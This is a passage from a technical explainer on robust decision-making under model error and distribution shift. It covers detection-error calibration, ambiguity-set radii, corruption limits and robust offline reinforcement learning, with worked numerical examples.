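Here $s_i$ is the standard error of option $i$, $t$ is the penalty multiplier and $\varepsilon_i$ is an upper limit on the bias. If the limit is right, the bound regains its coverage. The total penalty no longer shrinks to zero as data accumulate, because more data reduce the standard error but not the limit on the model's bias.

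In the example with 40,000 trials of B, subtracting 0.05 from B's bound alone lowers it to 0.563, just below A's 0.564, but subtracting 0.05 from both bounds leaves B ahead.

Sometimes the records limit how large the bias can be. Suppose the clinic knows that one patient in ten is missing, the recorded average is 0.60, and no score can be below zero. Then its estimate is at most 0.06 too high. More often, the analyst needs a model because the data that would reveal the model's errors don't exist. An 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.05 would require about 620 unbiased outcomes. Those outcomes alone would give an estimate with a standard error of 0.02, which might make the model unnecessary.

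Making every allowance very large doesn't solve the problem either. Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that if we allow for too many ways of being wrong, we may have little of value to say about the decision.

### Detection-error calibration

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent allow only for model errors that would be hard to detect. Their decision maker has one approximating model and wants a decision that also works well under nearby models. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) uses detection-error probabilities to judge how much robustness is plausible.

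Someone who uses a sample of a given size to choose between the approximating model and a rival can wrongly choose the rival when the approximating model is true, or the reverse. Okubo's *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions* defines the detection-error probability as the average of the probabilities of these two errors. It is one half if the models are impossible to tell apart and close to zero if they are easy to tell apart.

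Suppose the approximating model predicts an average score of 0.60 and a rival predicts 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. The best test picks whichever prediction is closer to the observed average, so the detection-error probability for $n$ records is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.05\sqrt n}{2\times0.5}\right).$$

The detection-error probability is 31% for 100 records, 16% for 400 and less than one in a million for 10,000. If the analyst guards against every rival model with a detection-error probability of at least 10%, the allowance is 2.6 standard errors, which is 0.128 for 100 records and 0.013 for 10,000.

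In this simple problem, the allowance shrinks as the sample grows, like an ordinary penalty, and raises the multiplier from 1.6 to 4.2. The reasoning is that an analyst with 10,000 records would have noticed a larger error and improved the model. But some errors cannot be detected from the records. If two models of the clinic match on recorded patients and differ only on missing ones, their detection-error probability is one half, however large the difference, so the calibration sets no limit on the bias.

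The data also don't determine the 10%. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) uses a similar rule to decide how far from a reference model the truth might be, and notes that the calibration doesn't depend on the observed sample. The analyst has to choose the detection-error probability, as with δ.

Models are easier to compare when they are set to the same detection-error probability. Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, study how fear of model error affects asset prices when people observe everything relevant and when they have to estimate part of it. Holding the detection-error probability constant, they find that the need to estimate adds little to the price of uncertainty.

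*Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) quotes critics' objection that the robustness of rules designed for nearby models "may be somewhat illusory" because policymakers face much greater uncertainty about models. It also reports that robust control has often led to a stronger policy response than the approximating model alone would, whereas William Brainard's earlier analysis of uncertainty led to a weaker one. Whether uncertainty calls for a stronger or weaker response depends on what the analyst is unsure about.

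### Criteria that distrust every model

A worst case over a confidence set protects against choosing the wrong model from a family, but it assumes that one member of the family is right. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues propose a criterion that treats the two doubts separately. Let $Q$ be the set of models that the decision maker takes seriously. The value of an act $f$ is

$$V(f)=\min_p\left\{\int u(f)\,dp+\min_{q\in Q}c(p,q)\right\},$$

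where $u$ measures utility, $p$ can be any probability distribution, and $c(p,q)$ is a cost that rises with the distance between $p$ and $q$. Distributions outside $Q$ can lower the value of an act, but those far from every model in $Q$ count for less. If the cost is infinite everywhere outside $Q$, the criterion becomes the ordinary worst case over $Q$.

The guarantee weakens gradually as the models get worse. If the cost is λ times a divergence, the act's expected utility under any distribution is at least $V(f)$ minus λ times that distribution's divergence from the nearest model. A lower λ, which represents more fear of misspecification, lowers $V(f)$ but makes the guarantee less sensitive to model error.

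Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the criterion from axioms about preferences. They show that certainty-independence, which Gilboa and Schmeidler assumed in their theory of worst-case decisions, would make the decision maker trust the models in $Q$ completely, so they use a weaker axiom. It applies if a person prefers one mixture to another and both contain the same constant act in the same proportion. Replacing that constant with a different one in both mixtures must not reverse the preference, but changing the proportion may.

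Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, distinguish someone who trusts a family of models but doubts the prior weights on them from someone who trusts the weights but doubts the models. They combine both concerns in one criterion.

With a chi-square cost, and as long as λ is large enough compared with the spread of utilities, the criterion reduces to

$$V(f)=\min_{q\in Q}\left\{E_q[u(f)]-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\operatorname{Var}_q[u(f)]\right\}.$$

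As with Gotoh and colleagues' penalty, the variance is for a single outcome, so it doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. Suppose A and B both have success-or-failure rewards, $Q$ contains the success rates in their confidence intervals, and λ is 2.5. In the version with 40,000 trials of B, A's value falls from 0.564 to 0.515 and B's from 0.613 to 0.566.

B still ranks first, even though its estimate is the biased one. The criterion penalizes variable outcomes, and both options have nearly the same variance. An option whose outcome did not vary under any model would receive no penalty, however wrong those models were. To correct the choice, the decision maker would have to know that B's records are less trustworthy than A's and include that in $Q$ or the cost.

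## When the world differs from the data

Researchers use "distribution shift" for two problems. Policy-induced shift arises when a new policy leads to situations that are rare in the data. Environmental shift arises when the process that produced the data later changes. A clinic faces policy-induced shift if it starts giving a rarely used drug to most patients, and environmental shift if the disease becomes resistant to that drug.

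Old records can show how well the drug used to work, if doctors sometimes prescribed it. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) describes pessimism as a prominent answer to this kind of mismatch. The penalties for poor data coverage in offline reinforcement learning are an example. But old records can't show how resistant the disease will become, however many there are.

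### The infinite-data test

We can tell which problem a penalty addresses by asking what would happen to it if we had unlimited old data. A penalty for sampling error would fall to zero, while the allowance needed for a change in the world would stay the same. If option A had averaged 0.70 over unlimited summer trials, we would know its summer value exactly but still be unsure about its winter value.

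Much of the theory of ambiguity sets concerns sampling error. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that most existing guarantees require the radius to vanish as the dataset grows, so they protect against overfitting but not against a large shift in the distribution. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) also distinguishes shrinking radii from fixed ones, which suit a move to a new setting. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) adds that choosing a radius to protect against future shift is "not purely a statistical problem", because it also depends on the decision maker's attitude to risk.

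If we know exactly how a system evolves, we can project old observations forward and may not need to add a fixed allowance for change to the ambiguity set's radius. *Data-driven ambiguity sets with probabilistic guarantees for dynamic processes* (2019) gives conditions under which the radius still shrinks to zero with more data. When noisy sensors hide the system's exact state, *High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2021) finds that the radius stays above a positive minimum, however many trajectories are observed.

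### How more data can weaken protection

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an option's value may fall by up to $c$ after data collection. A lower bound for the new value then needs a two-part penalty:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}+c.$$

The parts are equal when $n=\log(1/\delta)/(2c^2)$. With δ = 0.05 and $c$ = 0.05, that is about 600 records, and with more records the allowance for change is the larger part. If $c$ is half as large, the parts are equal at about 2,400 records.

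The last column of the table shows what happens if the analyst subtracts only the sampling part but the value falls by 0.05. The calculation assumes normal errors and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Old records | Sampling part | Change part | Total penalty | Chance that the sampling part alone is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.05 | 0.172 | 93% |
| 600 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.100 | 50% |
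| 2,500 | 0.024 | 0.05 | 0.074 | under 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.05 | 0.062 | almost 0 |

With 100 records, the sampling penalty happens to be large enough to cover most of the change as well. This protection disappears as data accumulate, as with the clinic's biased estimate. A bound with both parts holds about 99% of the time at every sample size in the table.

Cross-validation on old data can't detect a difference between that data and the world, because it tests decisions on records held out from the same data. If every record comes from summer, so does every held-out record. A larger dataset makes the held-out parts more like the rest, and cross-validation then selects a smaller radius. *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information* (2021) notes that people usually choose the radius by cross-validation.

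### The best radius for a known shift

Li, Mao and colleagues bound the loss in the new environment, in excess of the best achievable there. Let $d$ be the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions, and let $L$ be the steepest rate at which any decision's cost changes with the outcome. For a Wasserstein ball of radius $r$, the part of their bound that depends on the radius is

$$L\max(d-r,0)+\Lambda_r.$$

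The first term covers the part of the shift that lies beyond the ball. $\Lambda_r$, the cost of robustness, is the amount that the worst case over a ball around the old distribution adds to the cost of the best decision for that distribution. The remaining terms are a sampling term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and the difference between the lowest achievable costs in the two environments. The result assumes bounded outcomes and costs.

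Suppose $L=4$, $d=5$, and the cost of the best old decision changes by only 1 per unit, so $\Lambda_r$ is about $r$. The expression is 20 with no robustness, 5 at a radius of 5 and 10 at a radius of 10. The best radius equals the size of the shift, however many old records there are. If the cost of the best old decision instead changes by 4 per unit, the expression stays at 20 for every radius up to 5. Robustness helps only if some good decision is less sensitive to the change than others.

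To use this result, an analyst needs an estimate of $d$.

### Past changes between periods or sites

The record of earlier changes can be used to set an allowance for future change. Suppose A has 400 trials in each past year, and its average changes from one year to the next with a standard deviation of 0.05. Some of that is sampling error. Each yearly average has a standard error of 0.025, so the difference between two has a standard error of 0.035. Subtracting the sampling variance from the total variance leaves real changes with a standard deviation of about 0.035. If those changes are roughly normal, a one-sided 95% allowance is 1.64 times this, or 0.058.

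How precise this allowance is depends mainly on the number of years. With eight yearly changes, the estimated standard deviation could easily be off by a quarter, and more trials per year would help only a little. A conformal bound, which doesn't assume normality, would need at least 19 exchangeable changes for 95% coverage. The same method works for differences between hospitals or regions if the new site resembles a random draw from the old ones. It does not protect against a change unlike any before.

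Guo's predicted radius for share portfolios also relies on past periods. It doesn't shrink to zero with more data, but it combines ordinary daily variation, estimation error and real change in one number.

### A small sample from the new population

A few records from the new population can show how it differs from the old one. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, from October 2026, uses such records to correct an existing model without retraining it:

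1. For each new record, find the probability that the old model gave to an outcome at or below the observed one. If the model is still right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Estimate their actual distribution, which may depend on the context.
3. Move the model's predicted outcomes to remove the discrepancy. If only 30% of new outcomes fall below the model's median, the model's 30% quantile moves up to where the median was.
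4. Apply the same movement to every distribution in a Wasserstein ball around the old prediction. This changes the ball's shape as well as its centre.

The corrected set contains the new distribution with probability at least 1−δ if its radius, measured before the movement, is

$$\rho=R\left[e_n+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2m}}\right].$$

Here $R$ is the range of possible outcomes and $m$ is the number of simulated outcomes that represent the model's prediction. The term $e_n$ bounds the error in the second step with probability at least 1−δ/2, and it shrinks as the number $n$ of new records grows. The unknown change can therefore be estimated from samples, but only records from the new population count towards $n$.

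The guarantee can still require many records. If context doesn't matter and δ = 0.05, a standard inequality gives an $e_n$ of about 0.15 for 100 new records and 0.015 for 10,000. For power outages lasting up to 48 hours, those errors alone add 7 and 0.7 hours to the radius. The theorem also requires the new records to be independent of each other and of the data used to fit the model, and the outcome to be a single number in a bounded range.

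The paper tests the method in four simulated settings, with 100 to 6,400 new records. Only one involves a real change in the population, where the outcome's centre moves from 0.42 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. In that setting, retraining the old model eventually becomes competitive with the method. The method has a clearer advantage in the other three, where the old model has the wrong form, which retraining can't fix.

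A further test uses outage records from an Indianapolis utility. The old model was fitted to data from 2014 to 2016, and the method updated its correction every month from January 2017 to August 2024. For most of that period, the corrected model had lower and steadier regret than both the unchanged model and a regularly retrained one, each used with an ordinary Wasserstein ball. This is good evidence that the correction works when change is gradual and feedback is regular.

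The experiments are weaker evidence for the theorem's radius, because they didn't use it. The simulations chose the smallest radius that reached 90% coverage of average losses in validation data. The outage study adjusted the radius based on its coverage over the previous 12 months, so it relied on past changes too.

### Limits on corruption

Sometimes an analyst can limit how much of the data is misleading without knowing which records are. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, study a set that uses two distances for this purpose:

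$$\mathcal S=\{P:\ \text{some }Q\text{ has }\mathrm{KL}(P_n,Q)\le r\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{TV}(Q,P)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

$P_n$ is the empirical distribution and $Q$ is the corrupted distribution from which the data were drawn. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) radius $r$ allows for sampling error, and the total-variation (TV) radius ε allows a share ε of the probability to have moved anywhere. With $r=\log(1/\delta)/n$, as for the relative-entropy balls described earlier, the KL radius shrinks to zero as data accumulate, while ε stays fixed.

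Suppose δ = 0.05, ε = 0.05 and A succeeds in 70 of 100 trials. The KL radius gives a lower bound of 0.58 on A's success rate, and the TV radius reduces that bound to 0.53. With 7,000 successes in 10,000 trials, the two bounds are 0.69 and 0.64. Unlimited data would raise the second bound only to 0.65.

Chan and colleagues prove that no other well-behaved set with the same guarantee is smaller, whatever the data. This extends the earlier optimality result for relative-entropy balls, with its demanding standard of reliability, to any corruption up to ε. The smallest valid set can still be too large to use. If losses have no upper limit, moving even a tiny share of the probability makes the worst case infinite. This happens even without corruption whenever $r$ is positive.

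They trace this to the lack of assumptions about the true distribution. Without any, an analyst can't tell a false extreme record from a genuine one. If the analyst assumes that the true distribution belongs to a particular family, such as normal distributions with an unknown mean, the set can exclude many extreme possibilities. If that assumption is wrong, the set may also exclude the true distribution.

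Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, allow a share ε of records to change arbitrarily and the rest to move by a small average distance $v$. For a single feature with a standard deviation of at most 1, their error bound is of order

$$\sqrt\varepsilon+v+\text{a sampling term}.$$

Only the last term shrinks with more data. If 4% of records are corrupt, $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 0.2, so a small share of bad records can justify a sizeable radius. Nietert and colleagues then use the estimate's total error to set a Wasserstein radius, so the radius accounts for all three terms.

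### When only judgment is left

When there are no past changes, new records or limit on corruption to go by, somebody has to decide how large a change to guard against. Li, Mao and colleagues say the radius is then difficult to calibrate in a principled way.

Partial knowledge of how the distribution will change can guide the choice between distributionally robust optimization and robust satisficing. In robust satisficing, the analyst names an acceptable cost and minimizes how fast the cost can rise above it as the distribution moves away from the data. Distributionally robust optimization with a fixed radius is the better choice when the size of the change is known but its direction isn't. Satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the analyst badly underestimates the size.

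Their application is a stock network in which demand will rise by an uncertain amount. Satisficing had lower total costs when early orders were cheap and the analyst greatly underestimated the rise. Its advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive and eventually reversed when the analyst overestimated the rise.

An analyst can also report how large a change would overturn the decision. If A averages 0.70 over 10,000 summer trials, its one-sided bound for summer is 0.688. A then remains better than a safe option worth 0.55 unless winter lowers its value by more than about 0.14. Someone who knows the business may find it easier to judge whether such a fall is plausible than to choose a radius.

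### Robust offline reinforcement learning

In sequential problems, both kinds of shift can occur together. Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, describe records that an old policy produced in an outdated environment. Their algorithm works backwards like pessimistic value iteration, with a separate adjustment for each problem:

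$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\max\Big\{r_h(s,a)+\min_{P\in\mathcal U_\sigma}E_P[\hat V_{h+1}(s')]-b_h(s,a),\ 0\Big\}.$$

The set $\mathcal U_\sigma$ contains all distributions of the next state $s'$ within a KL divergence of σ from the estimated one. The penalty $b_h$ covers sampling error, so it goes to zero as the number of records of a state and action grows without limit, while σ doesn't change.

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 8 with probability 90% and to one worth 0 otherwise, so the expected value is 7.2. With σ = 0.05, the worst case raises the chance of the bad state from 10% to about 21%, which lowers the value to 6.3 however many records there are. The sampling penalty is

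$$b_h=\min\left\{c_b\frac H\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\iota}{p\,n}},\ H\right\},$$

where $H$ is the horizon, ι is a logarithmic term that contains δ, $p$ is the smallest positive estimated probability of a next state, and $n$ is the number of records for the pair. The theorem requires a large enough constant $c_b$ but doesn't specify it. Even with $c_b=1$, $H=10$ and ι = 20, the penalty stays at its maximum of 10 until there are about 80,000 records. It takes more than ten million to bring it below the 0.9 that the change radius subtracts.

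Dividing by σ makes the penalty grow as the allowed change gets smaller, even though setting σ to zero gives ordinary offline learning. This suggests the theorem is loose for small changes. Shi and Chi's lower bound comes within a factor of $H^2$ of their requirement only for very large changes, over horizons of at least about 6,000 steps. If the rarest next state has a probability of one in 6,000, the worst case can raise that to almost 40%, even at the smallest radius in that range.

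Allowing for change also requires better data coverage. The records must cover the situations that the best robust policy would meet in any environment in the set. If a complication affects 1% of patients in the old environment but could affect 10% in a changed one, the clinic may need about ten times as many records of it.

Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to problems with too many states to count separately. They build a set of models that fit the data, allow each model to change within a fixed set, and choose the policy with the best worst-case value over both. With enough coverage, the regret shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. But this regret is the gap between the policy's worst-case value and the best possible worst-case value, so the policy may still be far from the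 best one for the environment where it is used.

The shape of the change set matters too. Shi and Chi's KL set, like the divergence balls described earlier, leaves out any outcome that never occurred in the data. The total-variation set in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026), which studies how to imitate an expert from old demonstrations, can include next states missing from the records. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a divergence set for the same task and reports better results than earlier methods in simulations with altered dynamics. All these methods still need someone to supply the size of the change.

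### Counting the same error twice

Penalties for sampling error and allowances for change often have the same mathematical form. Ni and colleagues show that several conservative offline algorithms correspond to worst cases over sets of environments, such as one in which untried actions lead to an artificial dead end. The shared form makes it easy to use one number for both purposes, or to count the same source of error twice.

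In the example with 400 trials a year, the raw yearly changes already include sampling error. An analyst who treats them as pure change and then adds a sampling penalty counts that error twice and gets a total that is too large. The table shows the 95% penalty for using last year's average to predict next year's value.

| Method | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Raw yearly changes plus a sampling penalty | 0.123 |
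| Real changes plus a sampling penalty | 0.099 |
| Real changes and sampling error combined as independent errors | 0.071 |

The smallest figure is appropriate if the next change is like a random draw from past changes and is independent of the sampling error. If the allowance for change is instead a limit on what an opponent or an unknown process might do, the analyst should add it to the allowance for sampling error, because the worst change could coincide with an unlucky sample.

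A single tuned radius causes a different problem. In the earlier example with a possible fall of 0.05, a penalty of 0.172 covers both errors at 100 records. If the analyst still uses 0.172 at 10,000 records, the penalty is almost three times as large as necessary. If the analyst instead shrinks it in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, it becomes 0.017, too small to cover the fall. To update the penalty correctly, the analyst has to know how much of the original 0.172 was for sampling error.
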